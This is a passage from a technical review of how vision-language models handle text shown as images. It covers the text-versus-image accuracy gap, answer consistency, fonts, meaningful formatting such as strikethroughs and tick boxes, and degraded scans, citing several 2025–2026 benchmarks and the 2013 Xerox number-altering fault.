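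Van Sprang and colleagues also told models to transcribe the question before solving it, but used different prompts, and most models showed no such collapse. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 1 point on each of four benchmarks. On MMLU, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5 points and DeepSeek-VL2-Small's by 13. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 10 points on a set of equation puzzles. A firm that adds transcription as a safeguard would therefore have to test it with its own model and prompt.

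### Shorter reasoning from images

Sun and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because models reason less when the question arrives as an image. In their example, a hiker on a 12-mile trail walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and Qwen3-VL-8B is asked how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. When the question was typed, the model worked out that the whole trip must take 3 hours, that 1 hour and 6 miles remained, and that she must walk at 6 miles per hour. When the question was an image, it answered "12" with no working.

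According to the paper's abstract, image input makes outputs 5 to 19 times shorter. That range matches the average response lengths of two models, which fell from 618 characters to 32 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 115 to 23 for Pixtral-12B. The paper also gives 618 characters as the length of the hiking answer, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The range does not describe GPT-5.2, which had no gap between text and image input on GSM8K.

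The team sorted the models' wrong answers into categories derived from the data. GPT-5.2 first read 1,000 wrong answers and wrote a short description of each failure, which produced 415 labels. It then compared further wrong answers with those labels, while a person approved or rejected each proposed new label or merger of labels. Once 50 answers in a row had needed no new label, a person grouped the labels into broad categories. The team then classified up to 150 errors for each model-benchmark pair, 4,195 in total.

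Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of the mistakes with text input to 16.7% with image input, and format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the step-by-step working that would catch arithmetic mistakes.

The percentages don't fully support this inference because they are shares of all mistakes, and the total number of mistakes also changes. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes when the questions are given as text and 200 when they are given as images, and 40% are reasoning errors in both cases. The number of reasoning errors then doubles from 40 to 80, even though their share stays the same.

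The categories also make it hard to detect misreading. The closest one was for a model that "misread the question itself", and the classification prompt marked it as rarely used. The prompt also assigned any error involving numbers to the calculation category, so if a model read an 8 as a 3 and answered with only a number, the misreading would probably count as a calculation error. Human experts and GPT-5.2 independently classified a sample and agreed on 75% of it, disagreeing most over whether errors were factual or reasoning errors. The team acknowledges that its evidence does not fully establish the cause.

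Results from van Sprang and colleagues give some independent support. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.6% from text and 81.3% from images on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. In the GSM8K tests above, where the prompt asked for "only the final answer" inside a pair of tags, the same model scored 19.5% from text and 24.8% from images. The problems are not identical, but a difference this large suggests that the answer-only prompt suppressed the model's reasoning in both formats.

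Some models still scored lower on images than on text when given the same step-by-step reasoning prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 78.8% from text and 50.1% from images, and Google's open Gemma-3-4B scored 81.1% and 65.4%. Sun and colleagues recommend adding such prompts to visual inputs but did not test the recommendation.

### Training a model on its own reasoning

If a model can solve a problem from text but not from an image, its text solution can be used to train it on the image. Sun and colleagues call this self-distillation. They ran a model on typed problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and paired each with an image of the same problem. They then trained the model to produce the full written solution from the image.

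The training used about 7,000 examples and took two to three hours on one high-end graphics processor. It adjusted only a small set of added weights in the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K before and after training on GSM8K's own practice problems.

| Model | Image before | Image after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7 | 92.7 | 62.9 | 1.4 |
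| InternVL3-8B | 42.5 | about level with text | 35.5 | 0.2 |

Because the encoder was frozen, the language model received the same visual tokens before and after training, so those tokens must already have contained what it needed to solve the problems. This is good evidence that reading was not the obstacle for large, clean type on a white background. However, training the encoder alone also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's image accuracy to 85.3%, so the way the encoder represents text can affect whether the language model reasons.

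Some of the benefit carried over to other questions. After training on the maths problems, InternVL3-8B scored 68.0% on MMLU images, up from 33.9%. Its score on typed MMLU questions also rose, from 59.8% to 75.2%, which suggests it learned to reason more in general, not only from pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K fell from 62.9 points to 8.6 after training on MMLU alone.

Each result comes from a single training run. The training images were clean renderings, so the gains may not extend to faint scans, where characters can be lost. Customers who use a closed model through an ordinary interface can't retrain it this way. They could only ask the supplier for an equivalent fix or choose a model that already has a small gap.

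### Real pages

Results on real pages appear more encouraging. Sun and colleagues tested models on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, giving them either a paper's text or images of its PDF pages. GPT-5 graded the answers. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text and 77.3% from page images, and the other four models also did better from the images, by 10 to 34 points. The team suggests that real PDFs resemble the documents the models were trained on, whereas text drawn on a blank canvas does not.

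This comparison may be unreliable because the paper's main text and appendix tables contradict each other. The main text states that the team removed questions that depend on tables or figures. The appendix lists the same two scores under GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2, and describes the questions as the ones that do depend on tables or figures. If the appendix is right, the typed version lacked material that the page images contained. The other scores fit that explanation, since GPT-5's advantage from page images was 25 points on these questions and 20 on the full set.

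Missing figures can't be the whole explanation, though. The team also drew the papers' text as plain images. On the full set, GPT-5 scored 74.4% from these images, 75.2% from the real pages and 55.4% from typed text. If the plain images held the same words as the typed version, neither the figures nor the look of a real PDF explains most of the gap between the real pages and typed text. Something about the typed condition seems to have lowered the score, and the paper doesn't identify what.

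GPT-5.2 had the opposite result on SQuAD, the collection of Wikipedia questions that the AIST team also used, scoring 97.5% from typed passages and 85.5% from a screenshot with a typed instruction. The table gives 71.7% for the screenshot alone, but this may be a copying error because the appendix lists the same number for word overlap, a different measure. Some screenshots also came from later versions of the articles. In the published example, the typed passage and the screenshot cover the same facts in different sentences, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

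These two benchmarks show that a large accuracy gap between text and the same text drawn as an image doesn't necessarily carry over to PDFs. They don't settle whether models are less accurate when they read real documents as images, which is what a business would most like to know.

### Changed answers when the model reads correctly

Van Sprang and colleagues built their benchmark, REST, to separate misreading from other causes of error. Each question appears as text, as an image, and split between an image and the text prompt. The model also transcribes the image in a separate run, and the main results include only questions whose letters and digits it transcribed perfectly. The team left out questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained mathematical typesetting, and rendered the rest in large black type.

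The questions come from MMLU, ARC and GSM-Symbolic, plus 150 new puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few equations using three to five letters, such as 2A + B = 15, and asks for the value of another expression. The models could not have seen the puzzles in training. The puzzles also use so few symbols that nearly every model transcribed them all correctly.

The main measure is the share of questions that receive the same answer in all three formats:

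consistency = (number of questions x with f(text of x) = f(image of x) = f(mixture of x)) / N

Subtracting this from 1 gives a flip rate across formats. A second measure, the failure rate, is the share of the questions a model solved in at least one format that it failed in another.

| Model | Consistency (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 |
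| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 |

Removing the misread questions hardly affected these scores. GPT-5-mini's consistency was 90.7% with or without them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rose from 54.1% to 54.3%. Even the best models changed their answer on about one question in eleven for reasons that a transcript would not reveal. The type was so large and clean that it seems unlikely the models made enough extra reading errors while solving the problems to explain so many changes.

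Model size made little difference. InternVL3 with 78 billion parameters scored 80.8%, slightly more than the 14-billion version, and the 72-billion Qwen2.5-VL scored 1 point less than the 32-billion one.

Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs. The team used deterministic settings where it could, but GPT-5-mini does not offer them. It also ran the commercial models with little or no extended reasoning, so a firm that uses more reasoning might see less inconsistency. Low consistency on the puzzles partly reflects low ability, because a model that can't solve a puzzle with an open-ended answer may give a different wrong number each time.

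A harder version, REST+, uses ten renderings of each restyled exam question described earlier. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to all ten renderings for 67.6% of the questions, and the best model, InternVL3-14B, did so for 72.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the 90.7% above, because it is harder to give the same answer to ten versions than to three. If each rendering independently changed the answer 3.5% of the time, all ten would agree for only 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 70% of questions.

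The resolution results show that two models can fail in different ways on the same images. The percentages below measure consistency among renderings at one resolution.

| Model and questions counted | 50 dots per inch | 200 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all questions | 53.6 | 76.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, correct transcripts only | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, all questions | 71.5 | 83.6 |
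| GPT-5-mini, correct transcripts only | 75.1 | 84.0 |

Haiku's loss at low resolution disappears when the misread questions are excluded, so misreading caused it. Most of GPT-5-mini's loss remains, so something other than transcription errors made its answers less stable on the low-resolution images, which people could still read.

Van Sprang and colleagues looked for a cause in the open models' internal vectors. They gave each model 1,000 object names, both as typed words and as images of the words, and checked how often an image's vector was closest to that of the matching typed word. Models that matched more pairs also tended to score higher on consistency. This correlation comes from a small number of models, and a generally stronger model could do better on both measures, so it doesn't show that moving the vectors closer together would make the answers more consistent.

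### Questions that come with pictures

*VISTA-Bench* tests more than 30 models and extends the comparison to questions about a photograph or diagram. Of its 1,500 questions, 1,000 include such a picture and 500 do not. Each question appears once as text and once as an image of that text, while any accompanying picture stays the same. The team checked the rendered questions with a VLM and reviewed doubtful cases by hand.

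Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 81.9% with typed questions and 80.3% with the same questions rendered as images, while GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. Among open models, the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost 13.7 points and the 7-billion-parameter MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3. NEO-9B-SFT lost the most, 31.0 points. As in REST, a buyer couldn't have predicted the gap from a model's size.

*VISTA-Bench* attributes the gap mainly to weak reading, which is the opposite of the explanation in *Reading, Not Thinking*. One argument is that Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher than InternVL3.5-8B on transcription benchmarks and also had the smaller gap. Two models are weak evidence, and the order reverses in the tests by Sun and colleagues, where InternVL3.5-8B had almost no gap on GSM8K and Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest. A better argument is that accuracy was lowest with the smallest type and highest at 32 to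 48 points, as weak reading would predict.

Other results in the same paper support the reasoning account. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on questions about what a picture shows, 9.4 on reasoning questions and 15.7 on knowledge questions with pictures. Misreading alone would probably cause more even losses, although longer questions also give a model more words to misread. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B but clearly helped InternVL3.5-8B on two benchmarks.

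The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different conditions. With clean, large type, a missing chain of reasoning seems to cause the biggest losses, particularly in arithmetic. As type becomes smaller or more unusual, misreading causes further losses.

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "modality gap" for a different comparison. It replaces words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as a picture of playing cards for the word "cards". The benchmark has 1,516 questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models scored lower with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The drop was 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 47.4 for InternVL2-8B.

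Most of that loss has little to do with reading, because replacing each picture with an image of the written word made the gap much smaller. Adding blank images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than 1 point, so extra visual tokens don't explain the loss either. Some pictures may also be ambiguous. Two people identified the intended thing in 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of 213 pictures. If each picture had a 90% chance of being clear, independently of the others, all the pictures in an average question would be clear only about 62% of the time, though the surrounding words would often help.

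The 19.6-point average is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a scanned contract. It is more relevant to product pages or software screens where a picture or icon replaces a word. Van Sprang and colleagues found a similar effect with chess positions. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of yes-or-no questions correctly from a written description of the board, 94.0% from a diagram and 61.5% from a photograph.

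The difference between reasoning models and other models may carry over better. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Prompting the other models to reason step by step had no reliable effect. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about the same amount for the 8-billion-parameter version. Hua and colleagues conclude that the gap has to be fixed through training, and report that adding their picture-and-text questions to the training data reduced it without harming performance on ordinary text.

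### Why the studies disagree about fonts

Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font, while Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could move accuracy by up to 47 points. Sun's team calls this a direct contradiction and suggests that it arises because they measured accuracy while van Sprang's team measured consistency. That can't be the full explanation, because the variation of less than 2 points that van Sprang's team found, mentioned earlier, was in accuracy.

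REST+ uses DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font, all of which the team checked for legibility at the lowest resolution. Sun and colleagues instead used an ordinary font, a typewriter font, white-on-black lettering and a handwriting font called Priestacy. The handwriting font caused the largest losses, while the typewriter and white-on-black versions did little harm. In *VISTA-Bench*, three standard fonts gave similar results, but a brush-script font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%.

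The studies also differ in which questions they count. The REST team based its conclusion about fonts on questions that the model transcribed perfectly, which excludes any harm a font does by causing misreading. Suppose a model reads all 100 questions correctly in a plain font and answers 80 of them correctly. In a script font, it reads only 60 correctly, answers 48 of those correctly, and gets 10 of the other 40 right by guessing. Its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 58%, but its accuracy on the questions it read correctly is still 80%.

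In the REST+ data for Claude Haiku 4.5, font has a large effect when all questions are counted and almost none when only those with perfect transcripts are. Across all questions, consistency was 74.7% in DejaVu Sans and 54.9% in Courier New, and accuracy was 82.7% and 76.3%. With only perfect transcripts counted, consistency was 76.3% in DejaVu Sans and 78.6% in Courier New, and accuracy was 84.3% and 83.2%. Counting only perfect transcripts helps an engineer find the cause, but a company acts on every page it receives, so the figure for all questions is the better estimate of its risk.

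Finally, 47 points is the most extreme result among many model-benchmark pairs, whereas "less than 2 points" describes most models. A handwriting font might also produce a very large loss by causing a model to switch from full reasoning to short answers, as the change of format did with Qwen3-VL-8B. Response lengths by font would help to test this, but Sun and colleagues don't report them.

The REST team's finding that colour affects scores is less secure than its finding on fonts. Each question appeared in only one colour, so the red and blue scores come from different questions, and the published table compares each with a single black score for the whole set. Red scored above black in 12 of the 15 models, and blue scored below it in 10. Colour could cause that pattern, but so could easier questions in red and harder ones in blue, since every model saw the same questions in the same colours.

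The six colours together cover every question about once, so their average gives a fairer comparison with black text. That average ranged from 2.5 points below black to 1.5 points above it across the models, with about half scoring lower and half higher. Colour in general therefore did not improve accuracy, and the apparent gains from red and yellow are weak evidence that colour affects these models. A particular colour might still help or harm, which the team could check by comparing each coloured question with its own black version.

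## Formatting that carries meaning and is missed

In the colour experiments, models reacted to formatting they should have ignored, but some formatting changes what the words mean. A model that misses it can transcribe every word and figure correctly and still reach the wrong decision. A line through a contract clause means the parties deleted it. On a form that prints both "Yes" and "No", the tick shows which answer was chosen. A greyed-out "Pay now" button usually does nothing when a user clicks it. Some accounts show a loss in red with no minus sign, so reading a red 65,000 as a profit overstates the result by 130,000.

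### FontBench: naming the font, size, style and colour

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how text looks. Its benchmark, FontBench, has 250 images, each showing a phrase on a plain background. The phrases vary across 26 fonts, eight sizes, eight colours, four styles (regular, bold, italic and bold italic) and four scripts (Latin, Chinese, Arabic and Devanagari). Each image comes with four multiple-choice questions, one each on font, size, style and colour, at three levels of difficulty. A hard question might offer both Arial and Helvetica Neue as options. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

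| Model | Font (%) | Size (%) | Style (%) | Colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.8 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 26.0 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 |

The paper's headline figure for colour, 95 to 100%, covers four models. Of all 15 models, twelve scored 94% or more, one scored 89.2%, and Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V did no better than guessing. Style scores ranged from 23% to 34%, and with 250 questions, a score below about 30% could easily be luck. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly answered "regular" whatever the image showed, including 70.5% of bold samples and 80.0% of italic ones.

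Colour is easy for a vision encoder to detect because a single patch contains it. Boldness is harder because it depends on how thick a stroke is relative to the letter's height, which may span several patches, and to the typeface's usual weight. For example, at FontBench's 96 dots per inch, an upright stroke is roughly 3 pixels wide in both regular 24-point Arial and bold 16-point Arial. The encoder combines information across patches, so it can make this comparison in principle, but if training captions seldom mention that a word is bold, training does little to teach it.

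Zhou and colleagues then trained three Qwen models on 3,000 synthetic examples of the same kind. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on size rose from 44.4% to 66.4%, higher than any model scored without this training, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score on fonts rose from 36.8% to 52.8%. No model gained more than 1.6 points on style. The team concludes that style may need a different encoder design.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The training settings list only matrices that belong to the language model in Qwen's code, so the encoder was probably never trained to make the comparison. Some labels may also be wrong. FontBench treats Arial Bold as a separate font, so an image could show heavy letters under the label "regular", and Chinese fonts rarely have an italic. Real pages may also be easier, because a bold total usually has regular figures beside it for comparison, whereas FontBench shows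 one phrase alone.

The colour scores are encouraging for accounts that show losses in red, although a model that can name a colour won't necessarily subtract the red figure. FontBench has no questions about strikethrough, and missing a strikethrough in a contract can do more damage than missing an italic.

### Struck-out text

Bhat, Singh and Chhaya (2026) tested whether models apply handwritten and digital corrections in *When Ink Meets Pixel*. Their benchmark, IntentBench, contains 216 financial documents with about three corrections each, such as crossed-out figures with arrows pointing to new ones. They prompted general-purpose models to treat the marks as edits and return the corrected text, giving strikethrough as an example of deletion or replacement. A correction counted as applied if the new text appeared in the model's output and the struck-out text did not. The last row of the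 table shows a model that the team's employer, Hyperbots, trained for the task.

| Model | Deletion (%) | Strikethrough with replacement (%) | Arrow to replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 78 | 76 |
| o3 | 81 | 75 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 62 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67 | 62 | 61 |
| DocIntentOCR-7B | 83 | 79 | 73 |

Even the best general-purpose models left deleted text in place about one time in six, although the prompt had told them what the strikethrough meant. If a model handles each correction properly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every correction right in only about half of the documents that contain three (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

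The deletion scores may still be too high, because a model that skips a struck-out line by accident gets the same credit as one that understands the deletion. The reference answers are also uncertain. When two people independently wrote out the corrected documents, their texts had an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because they disagreed about where some corrections belonged.

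Bhat and colleagues' results contradict their claim that general-purpose models have no mechanism for interpreting correction marks. GPT-4o's F1 score on the whole text was 0.805, close to the 0.833 of Hyperbots' best model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower mainly because they made more errors in the unmarked parts of the page.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 4,317 pages. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software. On formatting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.4 out of 100, Gemini 4 Argon 89.2 and LlamaIndex's best product 93.6. These scores are a poor measure of how well a system handles strikethrough, because the 128 pages chosen to test it count for only one-sixteenth of the formatting score. A system could score zero on all of them and still reach 93.75.

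### Tick boxes

A tick is small, and its meaning depends on which label it belongs to. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann, 2025) tests models on 579 questions about ticked and unticked boxes in 88 public documents. About half the questions can be answered with yes or no. The models received page images, usually 2,048 pixels on the longer side, and near matches earned partial credit. People scored 97.5%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 83.2%. GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 59.7%.

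Many of the errors would look plausible in a database. One form asked whether additional tasking was required and had a cross beside "NO", but GPT-4o and Gemini answered "Yes". Another form had a tick beside "Master's", but GPT-4o gave "Bachelor's" as the minimum education. When a question called for a list, models sometimes returned every printed option, ticked or not. A check that the answer appears somewhere on the page would miss all of these errors.

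The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. In *ParseBench-2*, which covers forms from 30 countries, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 on forms and Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.2. These scores aren't comparable with the one above, because they cover typed values as well as ticks, and Doulcet and colleagues designed the scoring so that one critical error lowers a page's score by at least ten points. The same two models scored 92.7 and 89.7 on running text, which suggests that forms remain harder for them.

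### Formatting that never reaches the model

A pipeline that sends the model only a document's plain text loses any meaning conveyed by colour. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of 6,462 Word files of policies and procedures. In 10.3% of the files, this formatting appeared in a sentence that stated an obligation.

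The three Amazon researchers took 76 of these documents and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list every requirement that each document's author had singled out. The correct answers were the requirements in red or highlighted text, which the team read from the files' markup. They varied only the software that converted the files into text, and computed F1 over whole requirements instead of words.

| Conversion | F1 | Unmarked requirements listed by mistake |
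|---|---|---|
| The team's own, with tags for colour, highlight and their meaning | 0.690 | 1.1% |
| Docling, a widely used converter | 0.150 | 4.3% |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.5% |

Zhao and colleagues say that losing the formatting makes a system confidently wrong because the model guesses, which fits Docling's result. With plain text, however, the model listed fewer unmarked requirements than with the tags, so its main failure was leaving things out. Neither failure triggers an error message, because the converted text looks complete.

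The team also removed one type of formatting at a time. Removing highlights or colour lowered the score sharply, while removing bold, italics or strikethrough made no measurable difference. The correct answers consisted of red and highlighted requirements, so removing any other formatting could hardly affect the score. The result therefore doesn't show that strikethrough is unimportant.

In a smaller check of 28 tracked changes in Word, plain-text conversion lost the value entirely in 16 cases and kept only the superseded value in three. A model that receives only the old value cannot detect the problem, however well it reads.

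### Deciding which formatting counts

The earlier definition of style invariance exempts formatting that carries meaning, but it doesn't specify which formatting does. Unless testers specify this themselves, they can count a correct change of decision as a failure.

A supplier gives a customer credit if the customer made a net profit over the last two years or if its parent company guarantees the debt. The customer's application shows a result of 40,000 for 2024 in black and 65,000 for 2025 in red, which means a loss in these accounts. The parent company's guarantee clause is crossed out.

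| Formatting that the model uses | Two-year result | Guarantee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and strikethrough | 40,000 − 65,000 = −25,000 | Deleted | Refuse |
| Strikethrough only | 40,000 + 65,000 = 105,000 | Deleted | Approve |
| Colour only | 40,000 − 65,000 = −25,000 | In force | Approve |
| Neither | 40,000 + 65,000 = 105,000 | In force | Approve |

The correct decision is to refuse the application, but a model that misses either the text colour or the line through the clause will approve it. Suppose a tester makes a plain copy, with all the text in black and no line through the clause. A model that refuses the original and approves the copy is right both times, because the copy describes a profitable customer with a guarantee. Its flip rate on this pair is 100%. A model that approves both has a flip rate of zero, but it has given credit to a customer who doesn't qualify.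 Converting all text to black before the model reads it would always lead it to approve both.

A firm therefore needs a written list of the formatting that counts in each type of document. Let k(r) be the listed marks in a rendering r, together with the words they apply to. The requirement becomes

f(r(s)) = f(r′(s)) whenever k(r) = k(r′)

Formatting changes that are not on the list of meaningful marks, such as a new font, must not change the model's decision. To test the marks that are on the list, the tester needs pairs of pages on which a mark changes the correct decision. The tester should count how often the model gives the same answer to both pages in a pair, because at least one of those answers must be wrong.

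Parts of such a list already exist. *ParseBench* (2026) separates formatting that carries meaning from styling. For example, a struck-through price is not the current price. Its successor, LlamaIndex's *ParseBench-2*, also ranks the errors by severity. A lost strikethrough, a flipped tick box and a signature reported on an unsigned line are critical, a missed signature is major, and lost bold type is minor. Doulcet and colleagues describe these ranks as their own judgement and let users change them. A firm whose contracts use bold for defined terms might well rank lost bold type higher.

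Telling the model what the listed marks mean also helps. Zhao and colleagues compared text that only tagged a passage as red with text that also labelled it a critical warning. The label raised the average F1 per document by 0.085, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and only three of the six models showed a significant benefit.

The same mark can mean different things in different places. Red may indicate a loss in accounts, an overdue date in a schedule and nothing in a letterhead, so a rule for interpreting red in accounts should not affect how a model reads a customer review. Zhao and colleagues left green text out of their list because a wrong hint could mislead a model more than no hint. Bhat and colleagues left out circles, which can mark a deletion, an emphasis or a query. They want the model to keep the circled text and flag it so a person can decide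 what the circle means.

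## Scanned and photographed business documents

Ticks, strikethroughs and the figures around them can affect a decision only if the scan captures them. Different kinds of damage to a scan or photograph cause different errors.

JPEG compression, like low resolution, can make similar digits hard to tell apart. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards the finest detail in each, including parts of thin strokes and decimal points. A shadow lowers the contrast of part of the page, and a scanner that saves in pure black and white may turn the shaded area black, text included. A stamp across a total hides parts of the digits. If it covers the left half of an 8, the digit could also be a 3, because their right halves look much alike.

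Skew can cause more errors in reading the layout than in reading the letters. Suppose an invoice has lines 180 mm wide, spaced 12 points (4.2 mm) apart, and a clerk scans it at a tilt of 2 degrees. The right end of each line is then 180 × tan 2° ≈ 6.3 mm higher or lower than the left end, which is 1.5 times the line spacing. Software that pairs each item with the amount at the same height will take the amount from another row, even if it reads every character correctly.

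*CC-OCR V2* (2026), a document-reading benchmark, found that most models did worse on low-resolution and blurred images than on clear ones, and that shadows also affected the results. Scores varied less between photographs, scans and screenshots, so a sharp photograph may be a better input than a poor scan.

### The Xerox fault of 2013

A scan can also contain a wrong number that looks sharp. David Kriesel discovered such a fault in July 2013 and described it in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. A Xerox WorkCentre's copy of a construction plan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. Character recognition was turned off, so the machine had altered the image itself. In a scanned cost table, a 65 had become an 85, and the error was noticed only because the costs in such tables normally rise from row to row.

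To save space, the Xerox machine cut each page into small image segments, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one segment per group. It then used that segment in place of all the others in the group. If it grouped a small 6 with an 8, the PDF could show a clean 8 in place of the 6. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each segment and its replacement, which would have restored the 6, but Xerox seems to have left out that step.

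Xerox first said that its factory settings, the "higher" quality level and a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch, were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at that quality level and 300 dots per inch. On 12 August, Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug could alter numbers at every compression level. Hundreds of thousands of devices needed a patch.

The fault shows why plausible errors are hard to catch, although it didn't involve a language model. If the PDF already shows 85, a perfect VLM and a perfect OCR program will both return 85, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. Kriesel's examples were noticed because the numbers conflicted with the relative sizes of the rooms and the order of the costs.

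### Photographs of printed pages

*WildDoc* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much ordinary photography affects models. The researchers printed documents, charts and tables from three existing benchmarks and photographed each one four times, varying the lighting, angle, surroundings, creases and blur. They kept the original questions. The table gives scores out of 100, and the document scores include partial credit for near matches.

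| Model | Documents, original | Documents, photographed | Charts, original | Charts, photographed | Charts, correct in all four photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 96.9 | 77.3 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 30.3 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 90.8 | 37.1 | 24.1 |

People answered 97.2% of a sample of document questions correctly from the photographs and 98.1% from the originals, so the photographs were still legible. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost level on the original documents but 26 points apart on the photographs. A buyer who tested only clean files could not have predicted that difference. (Doubao, which had the best average on the photographs, comes from ByteDance, where most of the paper's authors work.)

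The last column also shows that errors cluster on particular questions. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B's errors were independent from one photograph to the next, it would answer 0.665⁴ ≈ 20% of the chart questions correctly in all four photographs, but it answered 45.5% correctly. Some questions are evidently hard in most photographs and others easy in all of them. Comparing answers from two photographs is therefore a weaker check than it would be if the errors were independent.

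These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests 58 models released up to September 2026 on converting page images into structured text. Its benchmark, PureDocBench, has 1,475 computer-generated pages, including invoices, contracts, medical records and logistics documents. Each page comes in a clean version, a version with simulated damage and a "real" version. The real versions are photographs of prints, photocopies and screens, or screenshots compressed by social media apps. The score out of 100 is the average of separate scores for text, tables and formulas.

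| Model | Clean | Real |
|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR, a specialised document reader | 87.2 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 72.0 |

On average, the 58 models lost 3.3 points on the simulated damage and 11.6 on the real versions. A firm that tests its system by adding digital blur and noise to clean pages could therefore greatly underestimate the loss from real photographs. The ranking also changed. TeleOCR led on clean pages but lost 18 points on the real versions.

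A score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the amounts are wrong, because a third of the score comes from formulas, which few invoices contain, and the text score counts an error in a footer the same as an error in a total. Errors also occur on clean pages. On one of them, the specialised model Logics-Parsing-v2 left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of company ratings, but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores.

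In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the kinds of damage separately. They printed all 1,355 pages of an existing benchmark and captured each page in five ways. Scores in the table are again out of 100.

| Model | Scanned | Bent or creased | Photographed from a screen | Difficult lighting | Photographed at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |
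| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

PP-StructureV3, a pipeline that analyses the layout separately from the text, matched GPT-5.2 on scans but lost more than half its score when the page was at an angle. This drop fits the earlier calculation about skewed rows. Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed across the five conditions.

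In Cui and colleagues' tests, nine of the twelve specialised models scored below Gemini 3 Pro overall, so the results don't support their conclusion that small, specialised models consistently outperform much larger general ones under physical damage. The top-scoring model, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, comes from Baidu, which also employs most of Cui's team. On PureDocBench, the same model scored only 64.5 on clean pages and 54.2 on real ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that its developers tuned it on pages like those in the older public benchmark, whereas PureDocBench's pages were new. A firm would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of its own documents than from either ranking.

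### Garbled errors and fluent errors

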